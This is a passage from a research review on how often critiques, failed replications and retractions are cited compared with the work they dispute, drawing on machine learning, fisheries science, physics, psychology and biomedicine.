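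This can't show that authors respond to failed reproductions, because they had no way to learn about most of them. Raff withheld the papers' titles when he first released his results because he worried that people would read "not reproducible by this author" as "not reproducible", and that this would cause stress for junior researchers. When he later released yearly citation counts, he added noise to make the papers harder to identify. As a result, nearly 100 failed reproductions can't have any citations.

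A more likely explanation for the higher citation rates is that people build on methods they can get to work. Papers with available code also had higher citation rates, which is consistent with this explanation. But popularity could also make a method easier to reproduce, by attracting tutorials and discussion.

Raff also reanalysed data from psychology, economics and the social sciences, in which an earlier study had found that unreplicable papers get more citations. His model showed no relationship between replicability and citations in any of the three fields. In medicine, which he had added to the data, replicable papers got more citations.

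Before building that model, Raff tried a simpler one that pooled the three original fields. It showed no significant relationship with Google Scholar's citation counts (a coefficient of 0.017, p = 0.15) but a very strong one with Semantic Scholar's (4.46, p < 0.001), even though the two sets of counts were highly correlated. He attributes the discrepancy to the pooling, because fields differ in how often their papers get cited and in how many of their papers happened to replicate. Anyone comparing citations of originals and critiques across several fields could run into the same problem.

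### Individual pairs

Schaeffer and colleagues compiled the best-known list of specific disputes in machine learning, but it gives citation counts for very few of them. The clearest case is Nakkiran's reply to Ilyas and colleagues, which has 2% as many citations as the original. Both works date from 2019, so almost all of the original's citations must have come after the reply. By the argument above, this ratio alone implies that the share of later papers citing the original that also cite the reply can't be much more than 2%.

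Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, but a citation ratio can't be calculated because its second author's scattered critical comments have no citation count. A citation database would show no sign of the dispute.

Several other papers on the list won prizes before critics disputed them. "Privacy for Free", an Outstanding Paper at ICML (one of the largest machine learning conferences) in 2022, claimed that condensing a dataset lets people train models that are both private and accurate. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no better privacy than a naive baseline, and that the supporting proof assumed something stronger than its conclusion. "Learning-Rate-Free Learning by D-Adaptation" won the same award in 2023. Francesco Orabona argued that its core contribution was eight years old. He also co-wrote the list, which exists to argue for a new conference track, so these cases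 are not a neutral sample. Schaeffer and colleagues give no citation counts for either dispute.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is the best candidate for a critique cited more often than the work it criticises. In it, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences against adversarial images, all from the 2018 ICLR conference, and argued that defences of a common type only appear to work. Paper Digest's March 2026 edition ranks the critique third among all ICML 2018 papers, based on citations in research papers and patents. It is quite likely cited more than at least some of the nine defences, but this is a guess because the ranking gives no counts for them.

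The comparison also depends on whether we count the defences separately or together. Suppose each defence had 300 citations and the critique had 900. The critique would have three times as many citations as any one defence, but the nine defences together would have three times as many as the critique. Fewer than 2,700 separate papers would account for the defences' citations, since many papers cite several defences. A critique of nine papers can therefore have more citations than each of them even if most people who cite the defences don't cite the critique.

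Another candidate is "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", a 2023 paper also led by Schaeffer. It disputes the claim that language models suddenly gain new abilities once they are large enough, and argues that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. For example, suppose an answer counts as correct only if all five of its words are right. If the chance of getting each word right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the share of correct answers jumps from 3% to 59%. The critique is well known, but there seems to be no published comparison of its citation count with the original's from the same database on the same date, so it can't yet serve as an example of a critique cited as often as its target.

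### Do critiques need a reusable method?

The successful critiques may be cited often because they contain something people can use. Athalye and colleagues gave researchers ways to test their own defences, and Adebayo and colleagues gave them a test for saliency maps. The Adebayo critique has 2,324 citations in one undated listing. Raff's results are consistent with this explanation. Papers with code had higher citation rates, and so did papers with more tables, perhaps because later authors can copy the results into their own comparisons.

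This explanation is plausible, but two examples can't establish it, because we picked them for being famous. We wouldn't have thought of a critique that supplied a good test but was rarely cited. Both examples also had the advantage of appearing at major conferences, and both covered several methods, so they were relevant to far more papers than a comment on a single result would be.

Beese and colleagues looked at papers where their trained classifier's score was far from the human one and found that it often rated very negative papers as very positive. Some of these papers had abstracts that criticized earlier work harshly and then announced a new dataset in the last sentence. The negative group is therefore probably missing some of the critiques that came with something reusable, yet it still received more citations than average. If the citation result holds up, this suggests that a reusable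 method isn't the only thing that helps critical papers get cited. The evidence is weak, however, because many critiques that remained in the group may have had one too.

A proper test would compare critiques that supply a method with critiques from the same conference and year that don't, and it would include obscure critiques. Nobody seems to have done this. The emergent abilities paper would be a good case, since it mostly offers an argument and some advice about choosing metrics.

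### Venue and format

Where a critique appears probably greatly affects how often it is cited, although the evidence is indirect. In Raff's data, workshop papers had lower citation rates, and technical reports such as preprints did no better or worse. If that holds for critiques, unreviewed preprints aren't necessarily cited less. Journal papers had higher rates, but Raff suspects this results from how he selected papers, because machine learning researchers generally prefer conferences.

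Schaeffer and colleagues find problems with each of several places where a critic can publish. Anyone can comment on submissions to the ICLR conference through the reviewing site OpenReview, but few people see these comments and they don't change the paper. Blogs and social media can reach more people, but the size of the critic's following may matter more than the argument. Nakkiran's reply was a short comment in Distill, so it is hard to tell how much of its low citation count is due to the journal and how much to the format.

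They also argue that critiques fare worse in peer review at the main conferences because reviewers may not care about the criticized paper or may have ties to its authors. Beese and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Among about 20,400 submissions, those that scored −0.6 or lower were accepted at a higher rate than the overall 26.7%.

Both could be right. Everyone who uses a popular benchmark has a reason to read a paper arguing that it is broken, but very few reviewers may be interested in a claimed error in one theorem. The acceptance figures also leave out critics who never submitted because they expected a rejection. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who sent a critical paper to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) because it explicitly invites reproducibility studies, and who still had to push back hard against uninterested reviewers. But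 a 2021 critique by Agarwal and colleagues won a conference award after re-examining over 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

### No routine way to correct a paper

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences can't force a retraction and don't let authors or trusted outsiders attach a correction. Authors rarely withdraw a paper, even after admitting a mistake.

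Some other conference publishers take the same approach as a matter of policy. IEEE is an engineering society that publishes many conference proceedings. In a statement quoted in *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (2020), it describes proceedings as a "snapshot" of what the conference distributed at the time. It will fix a misspelled author name in its database, but it won't edit a published paper unless the file is unreadable. Authors who find a mistake can correct it in a later publication, but because that is a separate work, readers of the original can miss it as easily as they can miss a critique.

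In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to revoke a paper's publication status for violations of its code of ethics. This remedy is for misconduct, which doesn't include an honest mistake in a proof. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) lists sanctions against people, such as warnings, suspensions and reports to employers. It doesn't mention correcting or retracting a paper, though it allows for "other action(s) as deemed appropriate".

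A field that publishes at conferences can still have a formal process for retracting papers. ACM, a computing society with a large digital library, has a formal policy on correcting, retracting and removing the works it publishes. It sets an extremely high bar for removal, and it keeps a removed work's citation page as a record that the work existed. Machine learning has no comparable routine and therefore hardly any retractions to study, so the research on citations after retraction comes from other sciences.

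A correction procedure would also be useful for critiques, since critics make mistakes too. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a 2025 refutation of a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". The critics first claimed that the defence wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Someone who cites the first version as a correction would be repeating claims that the critics have since revised.

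The conferences have started to make more room for critical work. NeurIPS accepted the position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues for its 2025 conference, and its 2026 handbook lists "Negative Results" as a type of contribution, with a warning that the bar will be high. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began as a small community experiment in 2018, becomes an official NeurIPS track in December 2026. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation. Papers must first pass review at TMLR. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the arrangement as an experiment.

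The track should make some critiques easier to notice, but it is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. They also wanted to include papers that accept an experiment's results but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. More importantly for citations, they wanted conferences to link each critique to the paper it disputes, as journals do with corrections. The track's announcement offers critiques a place in the programme but doesn't mention links. Unless NeurIPS adds them, readers of the original paper will have to search for the critique, which they will do only if they already suspect there is one.

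## Citations of rebuttals and critical letters in other sciences

Researchers in other sciences have counted citations on both sides of a dispute more systematically than anyone seems to have done in machine learning. In the best-known count, from fisheries science, Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn (2011) compared seven widely cited papers from *Nature* and *Science* with the 24 published rebuttals of them. The seven originals had 2,982 citations and the rebuttals had 323, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011). All the rebuttals are critiques, since they argue that the original authors misinterpreted their data, but they may not all be refutations.

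### Three ratios from the same counts

Banobi and colleagues reported that the original papers averaged 17 times as many citations per year as the rebuttals. Their totals also give two quite different ratios.

| Ratio | How to get it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 2,982 ÷ 323 | How many citations go to the originals for each one that goes to a rebuttal? |
| 32 to 1 | (2,982 ÷ 7) ÷ (323 ÷ 24), or 426 ÷ 13.5 | How many more citations does an average original have than an average rebuttal? |
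| 17 to 1 | Average citations per paper per year | How much faster does an original collect citations? |

The second ratio is larger than the first because there are more than three rebuttals for every original. The third is smaller than the second because the originals are older and have had more years to collect citations. The ratio of 17 is the relevant one for a critic estimating how much attention a rebuttal will get compared with its target. The ratio of 9 is a better starting point for judging how visible the disputes are in the literature, since readers can learn of a dispute from any of the rebuttals.

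Even the ratio of 9 compares citations over different periods, because some of the 2,982 citations came before the rebuttals. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, omits "per year" when it reports the figure of 17, so the figure looks inconsistent with the totals.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 24 rebuttals. Banobi and colleagues mention 11 rebuttals of a projection that the world's fisheries would collapse by the middle of the century. If all 11 are in the sample, almost half of its rebuttals concern one paper.

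### How later papers used the originals

Banobi and colleagues also scored how later papers described the originals, with 5 for whole-hearted support and 3 for neutrality. Papers that cited no rebuttal generally accepted the original uncritically, while papers that cited one were neutral on average. Only 5% of the nearly 3,000 citations were critical. The originals' citations didn't fall after the rebuttals came out, and support for them may have grown.

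Banobi and colleagues had to add a category for papers that cited a rebuttal as if it agreed with the original. This category held 8% of the papers citing a rebuttal, or at most about 26 papers, but someone counting co-citations would treat each one as showing awareness of the dispute.

Banobi and colleagues concluded that rebuttals had moved authors only from support to neutrality. The scores don't establish even that much influence, because authors who already had doubts may have been more likely to look for rebuttals. Neutrality could also be a sensible response to an unresolved dispute. Two of the three researchers had a stake, since Hilborn wrote three rebuttals of the fisheries projection and Branch wrote another. This doesn't affect the citation counts, but it is a reason for some caution about the scores.

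Branch's later study of the paper behind the projection makes the raw counts look less alarming. Boris Worm and colleagues had argued in *Science* in 2006 that losing marine biodiversity reduces the benefits people get from the oceans. They also extended a trend line to project the collapse of every fished species by 2048, which their press release highlighted. Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, read the passages citing the 2006 paper in 664 later papers. Only 73 (11%) mentioned the projection. About 40% referred to biodiversity and ecosystem services, and 39%, including those 73, referred to the collapse of fisheries.

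Therefore, at most 11% of these papers cited the 2048 projection uncritically, and fewer did if some of the 73 mentioned the dispute. Counting every citation of Worm and colleagues as support for the projection would overstate its support at least ninefold.

The papers that mentioned the projection tended to come from people with less reason to know about the controversy. It appeared in 28% of single-author papers, but in only one of the 57 papers with ten or more authors. The rate was 18% in journals from fields unlikely to follow fisheries research, such as business, religion and nutrition. Worm's co-authors mentioned the projection in only one of the 55 later papers in which they cited the original.

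### Why criticized papers have so many citations

All seven fisheries originals were widely cited papers in famous journals, and critics in other fields also tend to choose prominent targets. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (Radicchi, 2012) compared papers that had attracted formal comments with other papers in thirteen journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and journals in physics, geology, medicine and environmental science. In Web of Science citation counts from April 2012, the papers with comments had, on average, many more citations than other papers published in the same journal and year.

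Only 3.3% of the 74,157 papers in *Physical Review Letters* received a comment, but five of the 16 most cited did, about nine times the number expected by chance. The pattern was much weaker in *Nature*, at 1.1 times the expected number. The *New England Journal of Medicine* is a poor test because more than half of its papers drew at least one letter.

Radicchi acknowledges that his data can't show that criticism helps a paper, although his title suggests it does. Comments appeared on average 13.5 months after the paper in *Physical Review Letters* and about 8 months after it in *Science*, so the papers had too little citation history before the comment to compare with what followed. He suspects that researchers recognise early which papers will be influential and examine those more closely, though he also thinks a public dispute may bring extra attention.

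An invented example shows that selection could produce the whole pattern. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers, of which ten will get 200 citations each and 90 will get 20 each. Critics respond to five papers from each group, and their criticism has no effect on citations. The ten criticized papers will average 110 citations, against 30 for the rest.

Chen, Murray and colleagues measured how strongly critics favour prominent papers. In *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), papers that drew a critical letter ranked on average between the 66th and 68th percentiles of their journal for citations in the first three years. In *Physical Review Letters*, the average was only the 54th percentile. Some of those early citations will have come after the letter, so the ranks may not reflect critics' preference alone. Citations also predicted poorly which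 individual papers would attract a letter. A model using citations and publication year had a fit of 0.18 for PNAS, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower for the other journals.

### Comparing criticized papers with similar ones

Chen and colleagues used a matched comparison to test whether critical letters change how often a paper is cited. Their collection contains 595 letters in *PNAS*, 480 in *Science*, 238 in *Nature* and 1,831 in *Physical Review Letters* and its sister journals, *Physical Review A* to *E*. The citation data come mainly from a December 2021 copy of Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of papers and their references, with extra citation links for the physics journals. They posted the study as a preprint in December 2024, and there seems to be no journal version.

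They matched each criticized paper with a similar uncriticized one, then divided each paper's citation count three years after the letter by its count at the time of the letter. A paper that went from 10 citations to 40 would score 4.

| Journal | Matched pairs | Difference in growth | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | 143 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| *Science* | 291 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| PNAS | 284 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
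| *Physical Review Letters* | 558 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| *Physical Review A* to *E* | 307 | −0.20 | 0.02 |

Only the difference in the last row, −0.2, has a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. Chen and colleagues say that the criticized papers in that row grew slightly faster than their matches, so a positive difference should mean slower growth after criticism. They don't put much weight on this result, because it wouldn't be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. They label the differences as t-statistics, but a t-statistic of −0.2 can't have a p-value of 0.02, so the numbers are probably average differences in the growth score.

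The results for *Nature* don't clearly show that letters had no effect. The difference was positive in every version of the matching, and it rose to 0.45 (p = 0.001) when the citation counts in a pair could differ by up to 15% instead of 5%. Looser matching makes the papers in each pair less alike, so this isn't strong evidence that letters reduce citations to *Nature* papers. But 143 pairs are too few to rule out a modest loss. In *Nature*, *Science* and *Physical Review Letters*, papers that drew a letter in the year they came out also gained citations more slowly than expected, though this could be noise.

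Two of Chen and colleagues' choices about which data to include would tend to hide an effect. They excluded papers that journals later retracted, which probably removed some of the cases where criticism did the most damage. They also included some letters that didn't criticize a paper's claims. One member of the team read 214 recent letters and judged 90% of those in *Nature* and 95% of those in *Science* to be valid criticism. One letter that didn't qualify criticized a study of AI for breast cancer screening for not releasing its code, but didn't dispute its findings. For PNAS, the paper gives the valid share as 65%, 73% and 75% in different places. Including invalid letters can't explain the result for *Science*, where nearly all the letters were valid and the difference was almost exactly zero.

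About two thirds of the letters sampled from *Nature* and *Science* presented new evidence, such as a reanalysis of the data or a partial replication. The original authors' replies probably didn't settle matters for readers, because the replies were cited less than the letters. In *Nature*, letters with an identifiable reply averaged 26 citations in three years, while the replies averaged 4. Chen and colleagues also found no consistent change in how much the criticized authors later published or how often others cited that later work.

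Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl (2015), in *The incidence and role of negative citations in science*, found a small citation penalty for criticized papers that took a long time to appear. They studied criticism made in passing in ordinary articles, not in separate letters. Immunologists labelled 15,000 sentences containing citations, marking as negative those that reported a failure to replicate, a disagreement or an inconsistency. A program trained on these labels then classed 2.4% of the 762,355 citations in ten years of the *Journal of Immunology* as negative. About 7% of the papers cited in the journal received at least one negative citation.

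Like other critics, the immunologists mostly disputed prominent papers. Compared with all other papers, the negatively cited ones seemed to lose citations sharply after the first negative citation. Most of this gap disappeared when Catalini and colleagues compared them with papers of the same age and similar citation histories. The matched comparison still showed a small relative decline eight or more years after the first negative citation. Without matching, criticism can appear to raise a paper's citations, as in Radicchi's data, or lower them, as in immunology.

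Chen and colleagues followed papers for only three years, so they would have missed a decline that takes eight, and their results don't test the immunology finding. Catalini and colleagues may have underestimated the penalty, because they looked for criticism in only one journal, and some papers they counted as uncriticized may have drawn negative citations elsewhere. Even so, a small loss after eight years gives little support to Beese and colleagues' suggestion that critiques draw attention away from the work they criticize.

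### How many papers cite the letter too

A letter that doesn't reduce citations of the paper it criticizes could still be useful if later authors cited both, but few did. In the first years after a letter appeared, only about 10% of the papers that cited a criticized paper from *Nature*, *Science* or PNAS also cited the letter, compared with about 15% for the physics journals. Both shares then declined, though one would expect them to rise if news of the criticism gradually spread.

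Chen and colleagues think most of the other authors never saw the letter, and they looked for evidence in the topics of the citing papers. They used a language model to rank the papers citing each target by how similar their titles were to the target's title. If topic made no difference, papers that also cited the letter would rank at the 50th percentile on average. The actual averages were about 59 for *Nature* and *Science*, 57.5 for PNAS and 53 for the physics journals.

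These differences are modest, though statistically clear because each average covers thousands of papers. Distance between fields can't be the main reason papers leave out the letter. Suppose that 10% of all citing papers also cite the letter. Even if all of them were in the half closest in topic to the target, 80% of that half would still leave it out.

Not all of the 85% to 90% of citing papers that omit the critical letter cite the original uncritically. Chen and colleagues counted a letter as valid criticism even if it disputed only a secondary claim, and the fisheries case shows how few citing papers may rely on such a claim. Some authors may have cited a different critique. Chen and colleagues concede that their data excluded criticism in ordinary articles, blogs and private correspondence, and that they couldn't tell which authors had read a letter and found it unconvincing. They add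 that a few elite journals don't represent all of science, and that editorial rules vary. PNAS, for example, accepts letters only within six months of the original paper.

### What carries over to preprints and conferences

The preference for prominent targets probably carries over to alignment research, where critics have also targeted well-known methods. A difference in citations between disputed and ordinary alignment papers would therefore be poor evidence of the critiques' effect. A matched comparison would be better, but it needs many criticized papers from the same venue and year. Since 143 pairs left the question open for *Nature*, the disputes that people usually mention in alignment research would be far too few.

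The 10% to 15% share shouldn't be used as an estimate for alignment research, because conditions there differ in ways that could push the share up or down. Chen and colleagues regard letters as a best case for visibility, since letters appear in the same famous journal as their target, and *Nature* and PNAS link the two on their websites. Most critiques of a preprint or conference paper have neither advantage. The 2% figure from Schaeffer and colleagues implies that Nakkiran's reply on adversarial examples has a far lower co-citation share than the letters.

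On the other hand, many critiques in machine learning are full papers, and length may help. According to the Scholarly Kitchen, rebuttals of the fisheries papers did better in other journals than in *Nature* and *Science*, and they were longer there, averaging 7.2 pages instead of 1.7. Specialist journals may also have reached more of the right readers, so it isn't clear how much the length helped. Alignment research is also a fairly small field, so people who cite one of its papers are more likely to work on the same topic than people who cite a paper in *Nature*, but the topic results suggest that this would raise the share only a little.

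A citation penalty that takes eight years to appear, as in immunology, would be hard to detect in a field as young as alignment research. The first critiques that directly tested contrast-consistent search came out in 2023, so the decline wouldn't show until 2031. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" came out in 2018 and is only now old enough for the same test. After eight years, researchers may have dropped a method because something better came along, so a fall in its citations would be little evidence of the critique's effect.

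Branch read each citing paper to see what it used the original for, and his method is the easiest to apply to alignment research. It needs only a list of citing papers and their full text, not a control group or a journal that publishes letters. That text should be easier to get for preprints than it was for Branch, who spent months collecting his 664 papers and had to request 16 of them from their authors or through interlibrary loans.

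## Citations after failed replications and after retractions

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that papers whose results failed to replicate had more citations than papers whose results held up, both before and after the failures became public. This happened even though a failed replication should be harder to ignore than a critical letter, because it usually adds a new experiment and not just an argument about the old one.

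A citation analysis covered 80 studies from three large replication projects: 41 from psychology, 18 from economics and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. A study counted as replicated if the new experiment found an effect in the same direction with a p-value of 0.05 or lower. Half of the 80 failed. In Google Scholar's counts to the end of 2019, the papers that failed had on average 153 more citations than the others, or about 16 more per year.

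After the replication results came out, this gap narrowed by only about 1.2 citations a year, which could easily be chance. But the follow-up covered only four years for psychology, three for economics and one for *Nature* and *Science*, so a slower decline wouldn't have shown up.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also collected 2,461 later papers that cited the failed studies and classified 83% of them. Only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure, even counting those that mentioned only "mixed" evidence, but not all of the other 88% were uncritical. The share acknowledging it was 15% for *Nature* and *Science*, 12% for psychology and 9% for economics.

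### The figure of "153 times"

UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, turned the difference of 153 citations into a ratio. It says that papers that can't be replicated "are cited 153 times more", and gives a figure of 300 times for *Nature* and *Science*. *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*, in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*, then repeated the larger number. The original paper makes this mistake easy by saying that failed papers are cited "almost 16 times more per year" when it means 16 more citations per year.

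Andrew Gelman, a statistician, pointed out the error on his blog, Statistical Modeling, and said he would rather see a ratio, such as 1.5 or 2. We can estimate one from the published numbers. The 80 papers had 20,252 citing papers in total, or about 253 each. If the two groups of 40 differed by 153, their averages would be about 330 and 177, so the papers that failed to replicate had a little under twice as many citations. This estimate is approximate because the figure of 153 comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the three projects. A true ratio of 153 would mean that the papers that replicated had about three citations each, far too few for papers in leading journals.

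### Whether the result depends on the cut-off

Carol Ting raised a more basic objection on the same blog, and Gelman agreed. Sorting replications by whether they reach p = 0.05 seems to imply that every original study whose replication missed that threshold was a false positive. The psychology project's researchers had themselves warned against reading their results this way.

Cor and Sood (2022), in *Significant Error*, repeat a standard example of how comparing studies by statistical significance can mislead. One study estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of about 14, so the two studies don't clearly disagree. If the second were a replication of the first, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy would count it as a failure.

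Their paper includes two other measures that don't use this cut-off:

| Measure of replicability | Link with total citations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated or failed, using the 0.05 cut-off | 153 fewer for papers that replicated | 0.001 |
| Size of the new effect relative to the original | 85 fewer for an effect of the same size than for no effect | 0.057 |
| Experts' bets on whether the study would replicate | Fewer for papers that experts expected to replicate | 0.007 |

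The second measure best answers Ting's objection because it distinguishes near misses from clear failures. It points the same way as the headline result, but the evidence is weaker, with a p-value of 0.057. It would be a mistake to say that the result disappears because this is above 0.05, since Ting was objecting to that kind of reasoning.

Experts placed the bets before the replications took place, so the bets don't depend on the replications' p-values. However, they measure what experts found plausible. They show that implausible findings attract citations, which isn't quite the same as showing that false findings do. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also report that their main result stays significant with a stricter cut-off of 0.005, but this doesn't help much because the cut-off still divides the studies into two groups.

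The result is also weaker in psychology alone, where the gap is small and not significant. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, analysed 99 papers from the psychology project and found that citations differed by less than half a percent. But his estimate is compatible with papers that replicated having anywhere from about a third fewer citations to about half more than papers that didn't. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found the largest gap in *Nature* and *Science*, but the three projects didn't differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell whether psychology is an exception.

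The claim that papers that fail to replicate get more citations is therefore plausible but shaky. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that they don't get noticeably fewer. The 12% figure is also still fairly sound despite the objection, since readers should hear about ambiguous replications too, though omitting one is less serious than omitting a clear failure.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to papers with interesting results, but acknowledge that they can't test this. A reader of Gelman's blog offered a simpler explanation. Strange results are more likely to be flukes and also attract more attention, so papers that fail to replicate could be cited more even if reviewers treated every paper alike. Another reader wondered whether replicators had picked famous papers that looked likely to fail. That's unlikely, because the three replication projects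 chose their studies by journal and publication period.

### Citations before and after a failed replication

Even if papers that fail to replicate are cited more than others, their citations could still fall once the failure is known. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations over time for 98 psychology articles from 2008 that were the subject of replication attempts published in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with successful ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited the replication.

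This share is lower than Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's 12% partly because they counted any acknowledgement of the failure, including one that cited some other study. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* also found little evidence that citations adjusted, even under different definitions of a successful replication, so Ting's objection doesn't explain the lack of a response.

The clearest evidence of a decline comes from a larger sample of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) used Google Scholar counts up to the end of 2022 to model how citations to these papers normally rise and fall with age, then estimated how far the counts departed from that curve after the failure. On average, the papers got about 20.8 citations a year after the failure, 14% fewer than the 24.1 the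 model predicted without it.

The decline also grew with each year after the failure. This growth remained in all of the alternative models, although the immediate drop disappeared in one. The growing decline may be why the studies with shorter follow-ups found so little. Von Hippel's estimate of 5% to 9% is not far from 14%, so the studies' results differ less than their titles suggest.

Clark and colleagues had no comparison group of papers that replicated or that nobody had tried to replicate. They concede that something other than the failed replications, such as new methods or criticism of past practices, may have caused the decline. Psychologists became more suspicious of small experiments with surprising results after about 2012, which would have reduced citations of many of the same papers.

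John Bargh was a leading researcher on social priming, the idea that subtle cues influence people's behaviour without their noticing. Replication Index's *Citation Counts in Psychological Science After the Bubble Burst* (2024) reports that his citations had fallen to 49% of their 2014 peak, without any finding of fraud. That is a much larger fall than 14%, but it followed many failed replications across the topic and a widely read letter from Daniel Kahneman, so we can't attribute it to any one replication.

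Several of these studies also share data. Arslan, von Hippel and *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* all used the 2015 psychology project, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy took about half of their studies from it. The project's individual results may be unusually easy to overlook, because its report emphasised the overall success rate across 100 studies, and someone could know that most of the replications had failed without knowing which ones. But the original authors presumably knew the results for their own papers, and Arslan found no significant difference in how often they cited those papers.

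### Four replications that were hard to miss

Hardwicke and colleagues looked at much more prominent replications. Two of them appeared in 2016, each testing a single famous effect with over 2,000 participants. One was the ego depletion study, and the other tested facial feedback, the idea that a person's facial expression influences their emotions.

The two originals fared quite differently:

| | Facial feedback | Ego depletion |
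|---|---|---|
| Citations in 2015 and in 2019 | 56 and 41 | 191 and 199 |
| Favourable citations, before and after | 88% and 78% | 79% and 77% |
| Share also citing the replication, 2017 and 2019 | 13% and 41% | 20% and 18% |

Facial feedback is the more encouraging case. Citations of the original study fell modestly, and by 2019 two in five of the papers citing it also cited the replication. The ego depletion replication hardly changed how the 1998 study was cited. The two replications came out in the same year and were about the same size, so neither timing nor size explains the difference. One possibility is that ego depletion had a much larger literature, with far more authors who cited the 1998 study in passing.

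The other two replications, of the flag study and of a study on whether reminders of money change people's attitudes, came from the same larger project. For both studies, at most half of the papers citing the original in any year also cited the replication. The share was over 88% for a little-known 2014 study of ego depletion, but the replicators had used that study's procedure, so anyone discussing the procedure was likely to know about both the study and the replication.

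Authors can cite a study favourably after a failed replication if they have good reason to think the replication was flawed. Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 cases in which an article cited both the original study and the replication and still cited the original favourably. In 31 of these cases, the citing authors gave some argument in the original's defence. Across all the articles that cited both, Hardwicke and colleagues found 58 such arguments. In 45 of them, the citing authors said that the replication used different methods or that the effect depends on conditions. In 11 they pointed to other evidence, and in two they questioned the replicators' expertise.

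Most of these defences came from people other than the original researchers. Of the 45 articles that offered a defence, three had an original author among their authors, and nine had a past collaborator of an original first author. The other half of the favourable citations are harder to excuse, because they came from articles that cited the replication but gave no reason for setting it aside.

### How authors cite retracted papers

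After a retraction, authors no longer have to judge whether a replication was good enough. The journal has told them not to rely on the paper. Even so, very few of the citations that follow mention it. In articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) found that only 5.4% of the passages citing a retracted paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction, according to Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*

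This figure counts each citing passage separately, so an article that cites a retracted paper in four places and mentions the retraction in one of them would add three unacknowledged citations and one acknowledged one. The share of articles that mention the retraction at least once could therefore be higher.

Studies of narrower topics have found similar shares. Schneider and colleagues (2020) followed one fraudulent clinical trial and found that 96% of the later citations they analysed didn't mention its retraction. Sharma and Khurana (2025), in *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications*, add that the trial was retracted in 2008 for falsified data and that papers were still citing it 11 years later in support of a nutritional treatment. They also describe Hamilton's (2019) study of radiation oncology, in which 92% of 358 citations after retraction treated the retracted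 article as legitimate.

Some of these citations may do little harm, because citing a duplicated paper for a correct result doesn't mislead anyone about the science. This doesn't apply to the fraudulent trial. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 15,461 retracted articles. The retraction notices gave falsification or manipulation as a reason for 25% of them, mistakes for 21%, self-plagiarism for 19% and plagiarism for 9%.

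### How much retractions reduce citations

Other studies find that retraction reduces citations a lot. Sharma and Khurana report that Kühberger and colleagues (2022) found a drop of about 60% compared with papers that weren't retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi found a similar drop when he compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with papers from the same journals and years. Before retraction, the retracted papers had about 1.3 times as many citations per year as the others. That ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 in the year after that.

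The fall in the ratio from 1.3 to 0.47 means the retracted papers received about 64% fewer citations than they would have if they had kept their earlier lead. They still received about two citations each in that second year. The exact percentage may not hold up, because the analysis is a side result in a single-author preprint and matched papers by journal and year but not by earlier citations.

Mohasel Arjomandi also cites Memon and colleagues (2025), who found that highly cited papers lose more citations after retraction. This is mildly reassuring, since those papers could mislead the most people. In his own data, slightly under 0.5% of biomedical papers from 2000 to 2023 cited a paper that had been retracted in an earlier year, which suggests that the problem is small compared with the whole literature.

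Retractions can also reduce citations to sound papers on similar topics, according to research described in Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?*. The loss was largest when the retraction cast doubt on the retracted paper's findings, rather than, for example, when its authors had lacked permission to publish the data. Researchers therefore seem to pay attention to why a journal retracted a paper.

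### Two recent studies that found no fall

A 2026 preprint found that retraction had almost no effect on citations. According to The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers*, Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland analysed 172 clinical trial papers by the nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, published expressions of concern about 38 and attached other notices to 41. The remaining 70 had no notice. Citations of papers with and without notices rose until about 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined similarly.

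The notices came out five years after publication on average, close to when citations were peaking anyway. Without the 70 unflagged papers for comparison, it would have been easy to mistake the ordinary decline for an effect of the notices.

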